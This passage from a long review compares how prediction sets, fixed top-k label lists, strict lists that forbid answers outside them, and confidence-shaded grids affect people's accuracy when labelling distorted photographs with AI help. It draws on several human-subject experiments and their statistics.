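| Distorted, hard, short sets | 3 | 0% | 60% | 90% | 30.1 |
| Distorted, hard, long sets | 3 | 10% | 20% | 90% | 90.8 |

Multiplying each rate by the number of photographs gives an average of 9.2 correct first suggestions out of 16, or an AI-alone accuracy of 57.5%. This is consistent with the paper's appendix, which reports 73% on the ordinary photographs and 52% on the distorted ones. The same calculation gives average coverage of 77% for the ten-label lists and 95% for the prediction sets, which averaged 34 labels.

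People shown prediction sets were right on 66% of photographs, slightly more than the 63% with one suggestion and 64% with ten. All three groups beat both the unaided group (41%) and the AI (57.5%). Nearly all of the gain over the AI came from the distorted photographs, where people scored 59% with one suggestion, 59% with ten and 63% with prediction sets. On the ordinary photographs they scored 74%, 76% and 73%, about the same as the AI.

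Breaking down the distorted photographs shows the effects of the displays more clearly. The figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, except the 38%, which follows from the unaided group's average on all distorted photographs.

| Distorted photographs | AI alone | No suggestions | One | Ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | about 38% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
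| Hard, short sets | 0% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, long sets | 10% | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The AI's first suggestion was right on every easy photograph, so people made mistakes there only by choosing a different answer. They did so about 10% of the time with one suggestion, 14% with ten and 20% with a prediction set. Most of these people would presumably have been wrong without the AI too, since unaided accuracy on the same photographs was only about 38%.

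The number of labels may explain part of the rise in departures, but the uncertainty intervals for one and ten suggestions overlap. Accuracy on the easy distorted photographs was similar whether the prediction sets averaged 5 labels or 28, and if people did worse with five labels than with ten, length cannot be the whole explanation. The prediction sets also differed from the other displays in having no probabilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that probabilities helped people find the correct label, which would fit these results.

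Suggestions could lower people's accuracy on the hard photographs. Where the first suggestion was always wrong, people who saw it scored 16.9%, and people without help scored 23.6%, though the intervals for these figures overlap slightly. The drop is clearer on the hard photographs with long sets, where people scored 52.2% without help, 40.9% with one suggestion and 30.1% with ten.

The ten-label list contained the correct answer on only 20% of those photographs, so at least a third of the correct answers people gave with it must have come from outside the list. However, 25% of the people shown ten suggestions never gave an answer from outside the AI's suggestions on their distorted photographs, compared with 3% of those shown one. One explanation is that people can reject a single wrong label fairly easily and then have to search, while a list of ten offers them something that looks close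 enough. The researchers did not test this directly.

With the prediction sets, 48% of people never chose a label outside the list on distorted photographs, but this hurt their accuracy less because the sets contained the correct label for 90% of the hard ones. On photographs with long sets, reading through 91 labels left people with an accuracy of 51.1%, no better than with no suggestions.

People often choose a wrong label even when the correct one is on the screen. Zhang and colleagues report that, for ordinary photographs, the correct label was displayed in 80% of the cases where people answered wrongly with ten suggestions and 60% of those where they answered wrongly with a prediction set. Their coverage figures imply even higher shares, since the correct label was missing from only 2.5% of the ten-label lists and 5% of the sets for these photographs.

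Some wrong suggestions were still useful as clues. The researchers counted the steps between each answer and the correct label in a tree of word meanings. On hard ordinary photographs with short sets, people with one suggestion were about as accurate as people with none, but their answers were closer to the correct label on average (1.80 steps against 2.44). A suggestion that does not improve exact accuracy may therefore still help someone who only needs a rough category.

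People barely noticed the differences between the displays. When asked what they would pay to use the same display again, they offered an average of $1.70 for one suggestion, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for a prediction set. Each display had raised their expected bonus by only 86 to 98 cents.

### Beating the AI overall while losing to it on easy photographs

The gains on hard photographs were larger than the losses on easy ones. Since each person saw six easy and six hard distorted photographs, the accuracies can be turned into numbers of correct answers:

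| Correct answers on 12 distorted photographs | AI alone | One suggestion | Ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 easy | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 6 hard | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Total | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 |

With one suggestion, people lost 0.6 correct answers on the easy photographs and gained 1.4 on the hard ones. With prediction sets, they lost 1.2 on the easy photographs and gained 2.6 on the hard ones. Prediction sets raised both rates in the departure and recovery formula, but on this mix of photographs they added more recoveries than departures.

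These results depend on the share of photographs that are hard. If accuracy within each group stayed the same, people would do worse than the AI when hard photographs made up less than about 30% of the total with one suggestion, 34% with ten suggestions, or 32% with prediction sets. Below about 34%, prediction sets would also lose their lead over a single suggestion. Zhang and colleagues made half the photographs hard so that they could compare hard and easy ones. That is sensible for an experiment, but it gives little indication of how common hard photographs are in practice.

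The Wide ResNet's first suggestion is right on 82.5% of the full ImageNet collection, compared with 72.5% of the ordinary photographs in the experiment. People only about matched the AI on the selected photographs, so they would probably have fallen below it on the usual mix, where it makes fewer mistakes. With photographs as badly distorted as those in the experiment, people would probably have done better than the AI. Its accuracy across all the distorted versions was only 43%, so they would have had more of its mistakes to correct.

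The selection of photographs also happened to favor the prediction sets. Across all the distorted versions, average coverage was about 80% for the sets and 70% for the ten-label lists. On the 40 distorted photographs that people saw, coverage was still 70% for the lists but 95% for the sets. At 80% coverage, more sets would have lacked the correct label, and their lead of 66% to 64% over the ten-label lists might have disappeared.

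Jessica Hullman (2024), in *conformal prediction and people*, discusses this experiment from her own lab. She thinks prediction sets offered little on ordinary photographs and a slight benefit on distorted ones. They may be most useful, in her view, where designers expect conditions to change after calibration, because the coverage of sets fell less than that of the other displays. But she doubts that designers would usually foresee such changes. The sets kept their coverage by becoming very long, and some people saw more than 100 labels for one photograph.

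### Why the two experiments disagree

Cresswell and colleagues found a clear advantage for prediction sets, while Zhang and colleagues found a small one that depended on the photographs. The simplest difference between the two experiments is the length of the sets. In Cresswell's experiment, which used ObjectNet, sets averaging 1.68 labels replaced a list of three. In Zhang's, which used ImageNet, sets averaging 34 labels replaced a list of ten. Both experiments built their sets with the same method, but Cresswell's classifier chose from 20 labels, with a coverage target matched to that of the top-three list. Zhang's chose from 1,000 labels, with a coverage target of 95% and many deliberately difficult images.

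The fixed lists also gave people different amounts of information in the two studies. Cresswell and colleagues hid the order and the probabilities, so their three labels told people less than a normal ranked list would. Zhang and colleagues showed both on the ten-label list but removed the probabilities from the prediction sets. In each study, the display that looked worse was therefore the one with missing information, at least on photographs where the AI was reliable.

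Coverage also differed in the ImageNet experiment, but there it favoured the sets. The sets' largest advantage over ten labels, 21 points, came on hard distorted photographs, where they had 90% coverage and the fixed list had 20%. Cresswell and colleagues designed their experiment to remove this difference in coverage and still found that sets helped. Sets can thus help by being shorter when the AI is confident or by including the correct label when a fixed list would miss it. The ObjectNet experiment mainly tested the first of these effects, and the distorted photographs mainly tested the second.

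A follow-up experiment offers some evidence on how much list length matters. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025) recruited another 600 people for three tasks. In the image task, people saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. The classifier was again CLIP ViT-L/14, which was right on 70% of these photographs. It was more accurate for younger people than for older ones, so a single threshold gave the age groups unequal coverage.

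One proposed remedy, calculating a separate threshold for each group, reduced the largest gap in coverage between age groups from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points. This required longer sets for the groups that were difficult for the AI, which increased the largest gap in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. With separate thresholds, the odds of a correct answer were 37% higher than without suggestions on photographs of younger people and 9% lower on photographs of older people, although the decrease was not statistically significant.

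Across the three tasks, groups whose sets differed in length benefited unequally, and differences in coverage did not follow the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the length of a set affects accuracy more than its coverage does. That seems right when coverage is already high and differs by a few points. It does not hold for the hard distorted photographs in the ImageNet experiment, where people answered far more accurately with sets of 91 labels than with lists of ten because the lists usually lacked the correct label.

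### What a guarantee of coverage is worth to the person deciding

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it is unclear how a person should use a prediction set, because coverage has no simple relation to what people are trying to achieve. The coverage guarantee describes an average over many images, but the person has one image to label. A prediction set also does not show which of its labels are more credible.

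An AI might return the set "leopard, jaguar" for two photographs, with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.04 for the first and 0.50 and 0.48 for the second. The sets are identical under the threshold from the earlier example. But for the first photograph, the person has good reason to answer "leopard" unless they can see a clear sign of a jaguar. For the second, they should rely almost entirely on what they can see. The person could not learn this difference from the order of the labels, which Zhang and colleagues provided. They could learn it from well-calibrated probabilities, but it would then be unclear what the set itself contributed.

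People could reasonably choose the first label in a set, treat the set as a shortlist and judge the image themselves, or take the set's length as a warning and look again. According to Hullman and colleagues, none of these is the best way to use a set in general. The exception is a risk-averse person who wants to limit the worst outcome. That person can find each action's worst result across the labels in the set, then choose the action whose worst result is least bad. A doctor whose set contains both a harmless mole and a melanoma could order a biopsy on this basis without knowing the probabilities.

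This rule doesn't help in an ordinary labelling task. If a set has two or more labels and all wrong answers are equally bad, every label in the set has the same worst result, which is being wrong. Participants in both experiments were in this position, since they earned more for correct answers and lost nothing extra for bad mistakes. Sets might work better when some mistakes are much worse than others, but neither experiment tested that.

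Hullman and colleagues also point out that the measured gains over fixed lists are small, which is a fair description of the ImageNet experiment. The medium effects in the experiments by Cresswell and colleagues are harder to dismiss, even though they came from a comparison with unranked lists. These effects show that people can use a shorter list when the AI is confident, which supports varying the length but not necessarily fixing the coverage at 95%.

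Zhang and colleagues used 25,000 labelled calibration photographs to set their threshold. They note that training the classifier on such images instead might help people more than the prediction sets did. On photographs where the AI is usually right, a better first suggestion would help more than a longer list of alternatives.

De Toni, Okati, Thejaswi, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) prove that when people choose their answer from a prediction set, conformal prediction does not, in general, build the sets that give the highest average accuracy. It selects labels using only the AI's scores, without accounting for which labels people confuse. If people often mistake jaguars for leopards but never for tigers, removing "leopard" from a set can prevent more errors than removing "tiger", even when the AI gives "leopard" the higher score.

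## Forbidding answers outside the AI's list

In the experiments described so far, people could give an answer outside the AI's list. This helped when the list lacked the right label but hurt when people rejected a correct suggestion. A designer who thinks people use this freedom badly can require them to choose a label from the list.

### Strict and lenient lists

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared the two rules in a study of 2,751 paid participants, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs. Each photograph showed one of 16 everyday things, such as an oven, a truck or a bear, with visual noise added to make it harder to recognise. The AI was VGG-19, a 2014 design. Under the strict rule, participants could choose only from the labels in a prediction set. Under the lenient rule, they could also choose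 "Other" and pick a label from outside the set.

For each photograph, the questionnaires covered all 16 possible lists of VGG-19's top-ranked labels, from the first label alone to the full set. This let the researchers work out how accurate people would be at any setting of the threshold that controls list length.

People alone were right on 76.0% of the photographs, and VGG-19's first suggestion was right on 84.8%. With strict lists, people were more accurate than with lenient ones at every competitive threshold. (The paper plots the two versions as curves and does not print the peak of either.)

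The best strict lists also beat the classifier's first choice. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes people using such systems as more accurate than either people or the classifier alone. The researchers found the same in a game where 1,600 people fought a wildfire on a 10-by-10 map. Players chose which burning square to put out, while an AI blocked the squares it rated lowest. Measured by forest lost, people with the best setting did about 30% better than people alone and 2.3% better than the AI alone. The researchers picked that setting from dozens using the same games, so the 2.3% is probably a little too high.

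Part of this success follows from the design. A strict list of one label forces the person to accept the AI's first choice, and a strict list of all 16 leaves the person to choose without the AI's help. If a designer can try every setting from one extreme to the other, the best one is at least as accurate as the better of the two extremes. (The 2023 experiment departed from this slightly, because its rule sometimes produced an empty list, and people then chose from all 16 labels.) It took an experiment to show that some setting in the middle is more accurate than both.

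People were less accurate when they were allowed to answer outside the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by showing that people were wrong when the list contained the correct label more often than they were right when it didn't. But their count of wrong answers is too large for this argument, because it includes wrong labels picked from the list, which a strict rule would also have allowed. The direct comparison of accuracy under the two rules is better evidence. Much of the strict rule's advantage presumably comes from one-label lists, where nobody can depart from a correct suggestion.

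### Whether shorter lists make the choice easier

Shortening a list raises the chance that the right label is missing, but it also removes wrong labels that a person might pick. Removing wrong labels helps only if people choose more accurately when they see fewer of them. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call this assumption monotonicity, and it has a weak and a strong form.

The weak form is that shortening a list without removing the right label does not make people less accurate on average. The strong form is that this holds for each individual answer, so anyone who finds the right label on a list would also have found it on a shorter version that still contained it.

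Nobody can test the strong form directly, because a person can see a photograph for the first time only once. To test the weak form, the researchers sorted the photographs into five groups by difficulty and the people into two groups by skill. They compared accuracy across list lengths, using only lists that contained the right label. On the three harder groups of photographs, people were more accurate with shorter lists. The pattern did not hold on very easy photographs, where people were almost always right anyway and had little room to improve.

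People gave only about ten answers for each combination of photograph and list, so the test could miss exceptions on individual photographs. To see how much exceptions would matter, the researchers randomly swapped right and wrong answers between lists for the same photograph, which breaks the assumption. Even after they did this to every photograph, one version of their search method found a threshold whose accuracy was only 3.8% below the best.

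### Finding the best threshold from people's answers

A designer can learn how well people do with a threshold only by having them use it. The study's 120 calibration images gave 120 thresholds to choose from. A standard search tries each in turn, keeps an average and a margin of error for each, and drops any threshold that is clearly worse than another. This is slow because each answer provides information about only one threshold.

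Under the strict rule and strong monotonicity, one answer provides information about many others. Suppose the person sees the AI's top five labels, which are cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant in that order, and the right label is "bear".

- If the person picks "bear", they would also have been right with the first three or four labels. With only the first one or two they would have been wrong, because "bear" would be missing. Nothing follows about longer lists.
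- If the person picks anything else, they would also have been wrong with six or more labels, and with one or two. Nothing follows about three or four.

The search starts with the threshold in the middle of the range, and the first answer gives a result for about half of the thresholds. It then tests the middle one of those that remain, with a new photograph and possibly a new person. After about seven answers, instead of 120, it has a result for every threshold. It repeats this process and drops the thresholds that do worse than the others.

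Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez replayed the search 30 times on the 1,080 photographs outside the calibration set. Methods that used these inferences lost fewer correct answers during the search than standard methods. However, they require the true label after each answer, which may be unavailable once a system is in use.

### Right alone, wrong with the list

When a strict list omits the right label, even a person who recognised the object has to give a wrong answer. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call it counterfactual harm when a person who would have been right alone is wrong with the system.

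Under strong monotonicity, a person who would pick the right label from all 16 will also pick it from any shorter list that includes it. Harm is therefore the share of items that the person would get right unaided but whose list omits the right label. Designers can estimate this share before anyone uses the system, from people's unaided answers and the lists the system would have shown.

Suppose people alone are right on 76 of 100 photographs, and a designer is choosing between two settings:

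| Photographs out of 100 | Shorter lists | Longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| Right label on the list | 95 | 99 |
| Right alone, but label missing (harmed) | 3 | 1 |
| Right alone and still right | 73 | 75 |
| Wrong alone, but right with the list | 14 | 8 |
| Total right with the list | 87 | 83 |

With the shorter lists, people get 11 more photographs right overall, but they get three wrong that they would have got right alone. The longer lists reduce those new errors to one but leave more wrong labels to choose from. If the AI's first suggestion is right on 85 photographs, people do better than the AI only with the shorter lists. A designer who allowed new errors on no more than 1% of photographs would have to use the longer lists and accept fewer correct answers than the AI gets alone.

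The 2024 paper gives a method for keeping average harm below a chosen cap. The designer collects unaided answers and finds the shortest lists that stay within the cap, with a small allowance for chance. With 999 answers and a cap of 1%, the lists may omit the right label on at most nine of the items people got right.

Straitouri and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and harm on the same noisy photographs with five classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 69% to 85%. They had unaided answers from real people and used a statistical model to predict how people would choose from each list. Every setting caused some harm, except the one that always showed all 16 labels. The most accurate settings exceeded a 1% cap on harm, but probably only slightly, since accuracy peaked at a level of harm close to 1%, according to a note in the appendix. Real people's answers with VGG-19's lists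 showed the same trade-off. The trade-off almost disappeared on photographs with less noise.

These figures depend on the strong form of monotonicity. If only the weak form holds, harm could be higher by as much as the share of items on which the person is wrong alone and the list contains the right label. For VGG-19, this gives an upper limit of about 23% at every setting, even when the list shows all 16 labels and cannot harm anyone. That is roughly people's entire unaided error rate. An organisation could therefore guarantee a cap of 1% only by assuming the strong form, which nobody can test.

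### Who is accountable for a forced answer

The argument for strict lists is that people do not have to judge when the AI is wrong. Lenient lists require that judgment, and participants were less accurate with them. With a strict list, the designer decides how often the right label may be missing and can check the rate in advance. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare the restriction to automated systems that prevent pilots from taking certain actions "under normal operation".

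That qualification matters because strict lists are most dangerous when conditions change. The coverage of Zhang and colleagues' prediction sets fell to 72% on blurred photographs, so nobody could have scored above 72% on those photographs under a strict rule, however well they could see the object.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?*, a 2025 paper on sharing work between an AI and several experts, summarises earlier research as showing that strict designs, which forbid answers outside the AI's list, outperform lenient ones, which allow them. But the large comparison with real people covers only one task, in which crowd workers named everyday objects using only the picture, as the AI did. A doctor who has examined the patient has information the AI lacks, and so is more likely than those workers to be right when choosing a diagnosis the AI left out.

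A strict rule also changes who is responsible for an error. Suppose a dermatologist recognises a melanoma, but the list contains only harmless conditions. Any label they choose will be wrong, yet it will be recorded as their choice. They cannot fairly be blamed for not giving an answer the software did not accept. Most of the responsibility lies with the people who set the threshold and the organisation that adopted the rule. A cap on harm at least makes their decision explicit, because someone has to choose the number. The doctor may still have a duty to report the problem, but only if there is a way to do so.

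When the list has only one label, the person has no choice to make, and putting their name on the answer suggests a human check that didn't happen. This is more common with accurate classifiers. If the first suggestion is right on 96% of images, one-label lists are enough to meet a 95% coverage target, which requires the list to contain the correct label for at least 95% of images.

One possible compromise is a button that reports a missing label and sends the case to a second person. People would not have to submit an answer they believe is wrong, but they also could not overrule the AI on the spot, as they could with the "Other" option.

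### Fitting the list to the person

The lists so far consist of the top part of the AI's ranking, so any list that is not empty includes the first suggestion. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which including it is a mistake. In the example, with animal names added here, the AI gives "bear" a probability of 40%, "cat" 35% and "dog" 25%, and these probabilities are accurate. Shown a bear, the person guesses at random among the three. Shown a cat or a dog, they answer correctly 60% of the time and say "bear" the other 40%, so they never confuse cats with dogs.

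| Strict list | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bear | 40% |
| Bear, cat | 41% |
| Bear, cat, dog | 49% |
| Cat, dog | 60% |

The best list leaves out "bear", the AI's first suggestion, because it is the only label that confuses this person. But without that label they get every photograph of a bear wrong, including the third they would have got right alone, so the list causes counterfactual harm on 13% of all photographs. Fitting a list to someone's confusions can therefore worsen the conflict between accuracy and harm.

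De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case when there are many labels. They propose a shortcut that needs a table of how often the person mistakes each label for each other one. For every k, it builds a list from the AI's top k labels by repeatedly adding the label that gives the highest expected accuracy. The person sees the best list found at any point. With 16 labels, the shortcut did as well as checking every possible list.

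| Noise level | People alone | VGG-19 alone | Best list cut from the ranking | List fitted to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (lowest) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 (highest) | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Ordinary strict lists beat VGG-19 by five to seven points here, and fitting them to the person added at most 1.4 more. But the users in the last two columns were simulated. They chose according to the same table of confusions that the method used, so those columns don't test the method on people who behave unexpectedly.

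The best list length also depends on the person. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme users: an expert who is right whenever the correct label is on the list, and a guesser who picks from the list at random. If every list has ten labels and coverage is 95%, the expert scores 95% and the guesser 9.5%. With two labels and 80% coverage, the expert drops to 80% and the guesser rises to 40%.

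Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, reverse the order, so the person first proposes a set of plausible labels and the AI then removes some and adds others. The AI applies one threshold to labels the person proposed and another to the rest. The designer limits how often the AI may remove a correct label the person included, and sets how often it must add a correct label the person missed.

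On the noisiest photographs, sets made from people's two most common answers contained the right label 80% of the time. After the AI changed these sets, they contained it 90% of the time and averaged 1.49 labels. The AI's own sets averaged 1.65 labels for about the same coverage. Each human set combined several people's answers, and nobody chose a final label, so these figures measure the quality of the sets, not joint accuracy.

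When several people are available, a system can also choose who answers. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, ask everyone for a first answer, then select people for each image based on the AI's prediction set and which labels each person tends to confuse. The selected people choose again from the set, and a majority vote typically decides the result. In simulations based on real human answers, this was more accurate than picking people at random. But the method excludes anyone whose first answer is outside the set, so when the set lacks the right label, it excludes everyone whose first answer was correct.

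Hullman and colleagues suggest giving experts more control, for example by letting them query a set about the outcomes that matter most to them. Two papers from 2026 also give more weight to what the user needs. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* works out the set and the rule for acting on it together, to limit the expected loss in the worst case that the coverage guarantee allows. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* extends Noorani and colleagues' approach to exchanges in which the AI contributes several times, and lets users define what counts as harm. In such exchanges, the AI's earlier lists can influence what the person proposes next, so people's behavior without the AI no longer reliably predicts their behavior with it.

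## Showing the AI's confidence in every label at once

A list that shows only some of the labels may leave out the right one. When a task has few labels, designers can avoid this by showing all of them and colouring each one by the AI's confidence in it. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) tested such a display with 132 crowd workers in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*.

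### Sixteen squares in shades of green

The workers sorted 256 photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bird, bottle and truck. The team added phase noise to make most of the photographs harder to recognise. Any image can be broken down into waves of light and dark, with broad waves forming large areas and fine waves forming edges and texture. Phase noise keeps the strength of each wave but shifts its position by a random amount, so edges no longer line up and shapes blend into the background. The eight noise levels had maximum shifts of 0, 80, 95, 110, 125, 140, 155 and 170 degrees. Each level had 32 photographs, two from each category.

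The photograph was on the left of the screen, with 16 answer buttons in the middle and a second grid of the same 16 categories on the right. The software shaded each square in the second grid from white to dark green according to the probability the AI gave that category. One square was very dark when the AI was almost certain, and several were pale when it was unsure. The grid didn't rank the categories by position, so people learned the AI's order of preference from colour. It included every category, so a missing label could never prevent someone from correcting the AI. People submitted each answer with low, medium or high confidence.

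The AI was VGG-19, the 2014 network that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also used. The team trained it on noisy photographs for different lengths of time to produce three versions: classifier A was less accurate than people, B was about as accurate, and C was more accurate. Each person worked with one version. Nobody told them how accurate it was, but they saw the right answer after every photograph, so they could estimate it.

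### Advice with the picture or after a first answer

In the 2022 study, people saw the shading together with the photograph on 192 trials and had no help on the other 64. This resembles how people would use such a tool at work, but it doesn't show what they would have answered alone. Someone who agrees with the AI may have followed it or recognised the object themselves. The usual alternative is to ask for a first answer, then show the advice and let the person change it. The team tested 60 people with the first procedure and 75 with the second.

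| Classifier | AI alone against people alone | Joint accuracy, advice with picture | Joint accuracy, advice after first answer | Joint accuracy against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Worse | 57% | 56% | Higher |
| B | Similar | 62% | 61% | About equal |
| C | Better | 68% | 65% | About equal |

The team plotted the accuracy of people alone and of the AI alone as curves but did not print the values for each noise level. People were nearly always right on undistorted photographs and close to guessing, at about 6%, when the noise was strongest. The shading helped most at intermediate noise levels. In De Toni and colleagues' figures for the same kind of noise, unaided accuracy fell from 90% at level 80 to 60% at level 125.

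The researchers describe all three results as complementarity because they include cases where joint accuracy only equals that of the better partner. Under the stricter definition, which requires beating both, only the result with classifier A clearly qualifies. People were more accurate than A on their own, and more accurate still with its help. A meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found that combining people with AI tended to bring gains where people were more accurate than the AI and losses where the AI was more accurate. The result with classifier A fits this pattern, while the result with classifier C was slightly better than the pattern would suggest, since people using C roughly matched its accuracy, which was higher than theirs alone.

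Joint accuracy was similar under the two procedures. The team's statistical test favoured no difference for all three classifiers, but with only 20 to 25 people per classifier in each procedure, it could not rule out a modest difference. Timing did matter in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first can therefore protect people from bad advice but also make them resist good advice. If the two effects are about the same size, they cancel out in average accuracy.

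### Inferring when people took the advice

People saw the AI's advice together with the picture, so their unaided first answers were not recorded. To find out how people used the advice, the team built a statistical model that estimates those answers. The model estimates each person's skill from their trials without AI, and each photograph's difficulty from the answers of about 15 other people who labelled it without help. From these two estimates, it calculates p, the probability that the person would have recognised the photograph alone. It also estimates how confident they would have been.

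The model then assumes that people keep their own answer if the AI agrees with it. If the AI disagrees, they switch to its top choice with probability s. This gives two formulas for the chance of a correct final answer:

- When the AI is right: p + (1 − p)s
- When the AI is wrong: p(1 − s)

Suppose 60% of people would recognise a photograph on their own, but 84% answer correctly when shown the AI's correct advice. Of every 100 people, 40 would have been wrong alone and 24 of those must have switched, so s is 24/40, or 0.6.

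The formulas also explain what it takes to beat the AI. If someone switches at the same rate s on every photograph, their joint accuracy is a weighted average of their own accuracy, h, and the AI's, a:

joint accuracy = (1 − s)h + sa

Suppose someone who is right 55% of the time works with an AI that is right 50% of the time. If they switch to the AI's answer equally often on all photographs, their expected accuracy is an average of the two, so it falls between 50% and 55%. To score above 55%, they have to switch more often on photographs where the AI is more likely to be right than they are. The gains with classifier A are therefore good evidence that people were selective about when they switched.

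The team let s depend on the person's confidence (three levels), the AI's confidence (four levels) and the classifier. People switched most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and they accepted more advice from the more accurate classifiers. To check these estimates, the team counted how often the 75 people who recorded a first answer actually switched. The pattern was similar, although the rates differed.

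People can use a shaded grid to reach a correct answer that is neither their own first guess nor the AI's top choice. Someone who thinks a blurred animal is a cat may see that the AI's darkest square is "bear" and its second darkest is "dog", look again, and correctly answer "dog". The model leaves this out, because its final answer has to be either the person's own or the AI's top choice. This may be one reason why the model somewhat underestimated how much the AI helped when the team tested it on answers it had not been fitted to.

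The model also simplifies by spreading people's wrong answers evenly over the 15 wrong categories. Real mistakes cluster, because a blurred dog looks more like a cat than like an oven. If the AI makes the same mistakes, some people who reached the wrong label unaided will look as if they had followed the AI. Marques Mourato and Boidot (2026), in *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior*, reanalysed the team's data and argue that its table of switching rates needs refinement to explain unexpected results. They are also testing a simpler model on sonar analysts, who use advice from two people and an AI to decide whether an object is a mine.

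### How close people came to the best policy

The team used the switching rates to examine how much more accurate people could have been with the same advice. A computer search found the switching rate that gave the highest accuracy for each combination of human and AI confidence. These rates were always 0 or 1, because it is best to switch every time if the AI is more likely to be right than the person, and never to switch otherwise. Real people switched some of the time.

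The team also generated policies with a random switching rate for each combination and compared people's average policy with them. People's average policy did better than 97% of the random policies with classifier A, 87% with B and 92% with C. Most individuals ranked highly too, though a few used the advice poorly.

These percentiles are not very hard to reach, because a random policy may follow an uncertain AI and ignore a confident one. Policies with twelve random rates also tend to have middling accuracy, because good and bad choices cancel out. If all twelve combinations mattered equally, a policy at the 97th percentile would be only about two thirds of the way from the worst possible accuracy to the best, and one at the 87th percentile about 60% of the way. People would be closer to the best policy if a few combinations mattered much more than the rest.

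The 2022 study of 132 workers used a more demanding standard, counting a photograph as correct if either the person or the AI would have been right alone. Liu and colleagues made the same answer-key calculation for CIFAR-10. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues report that the workers came close to this standard with all three classifiers, and conclude that the workers used the advice nearly optimally.

With B and C, however, joint accuracy was close to the AI's own accuracy as well as to the answer-key level. The answer-key level was therefore not far above the AI's accuracy, and people had little to add. The easiest and hardest photographs also narrow the gap, because almost everyone is right on undistorted pictures and almost nobody is right at the highest noise levels, so good and bad use of advice give similar scores. People could also exceed the answer-key level with this display, by finding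 among the paler squares a right answer that neither they nor the AI had put first.

The researchers also tested for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, by comparing people with a hypothetical person who always copied the AI. People did clearly better than this with classifier A, and with all three classifiers their answers differed from pure copying once the researchers took confidence into account. These results rule out blind copying, but not a milder bias in which people accept too many wrong suggestions while still rejecting some.

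### Full shading against one highlighted label

Shading all 16 categories gives people more information than highlighting the AI's first suggestion, but it did not always help. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) tested the two displays on 135 people, who gave a first answer before seeing any advice. One group saw the full shading, and the other saw only the AI's top category, always in the same dark green.

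Classifiers A and B differed from the earlier versions. This time the team did not train A on noisy pictures, which made it much less accurate than people. B was again about as accurate as people, and C was more accurate. The table shows the effect of full shading compared with one highlighted label, after adjusting for noise level.

| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer | Odds of changing the first answer |
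|---|---|---|
| A (much worse than people) | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| B (similar to people) | No significant difference | 41% higher |
| C (better than people) | 14% higher | 30% lower |

Changes in odds look larger than the same changes in percentage points. If people were right 60% of the time with one highlighted label, these odds would mean they were right about 54% of the time with A's full shading and 63% with C's. If they changed 30% of their first answers with one highlighted label, they would change about 40% with A's full shading and 23% with C's.

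Full shading thus made people change their answers more often with the worst classifier and less often with the best one. The loss with A is unsurprising because A was much less accurate than the people it advised, so moving towards its answers would lower their accuracy on average.

People's scores rose with C even though they switched less often. C was more accurate than people, so switching less across the board would have lowered their scores. They must have mainly given up changes that would have been wrong, or used the shading to choose better ones. The researchers favour the first explanation. In their view, when only one label was shown, people could see that C was usually right but not when it was unsure, and they followed it even when they had good reason to trust themselves. With the shading, they could see when C was unsure and keep their own answer. The drop in switching was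 concentrated among answers that people had given with high confidence.

The colours can help only if the AI's confidence indicates which labels are likely to be right. Of the three classifiers, A's stated confidence matched its accuracy worst, and the researchers suspect that its shading misled people. A had never been trained on noisy pictures, so a dark square was a poor guide to whether it had recognised one. But A was also the least accurate classifier, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* found larger gains with more informative confidence, which partly supports the researchers' explanation, but informative confidence is not necessarily well calibrated. An AI that stated 90% confidence on every right answer and 80% on every wrong one would distinguish them perfectly and still be badly calibrated.

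The measure of switching is also somewhat ambiguous because it counted any change of answer, not only changes to the AI's first suggestion. A single highlighted label offers one obvious alternative, while a shaded grid may offer four or five, so some of the extra changes with A and B may have been to the AI's second or third suggestion.

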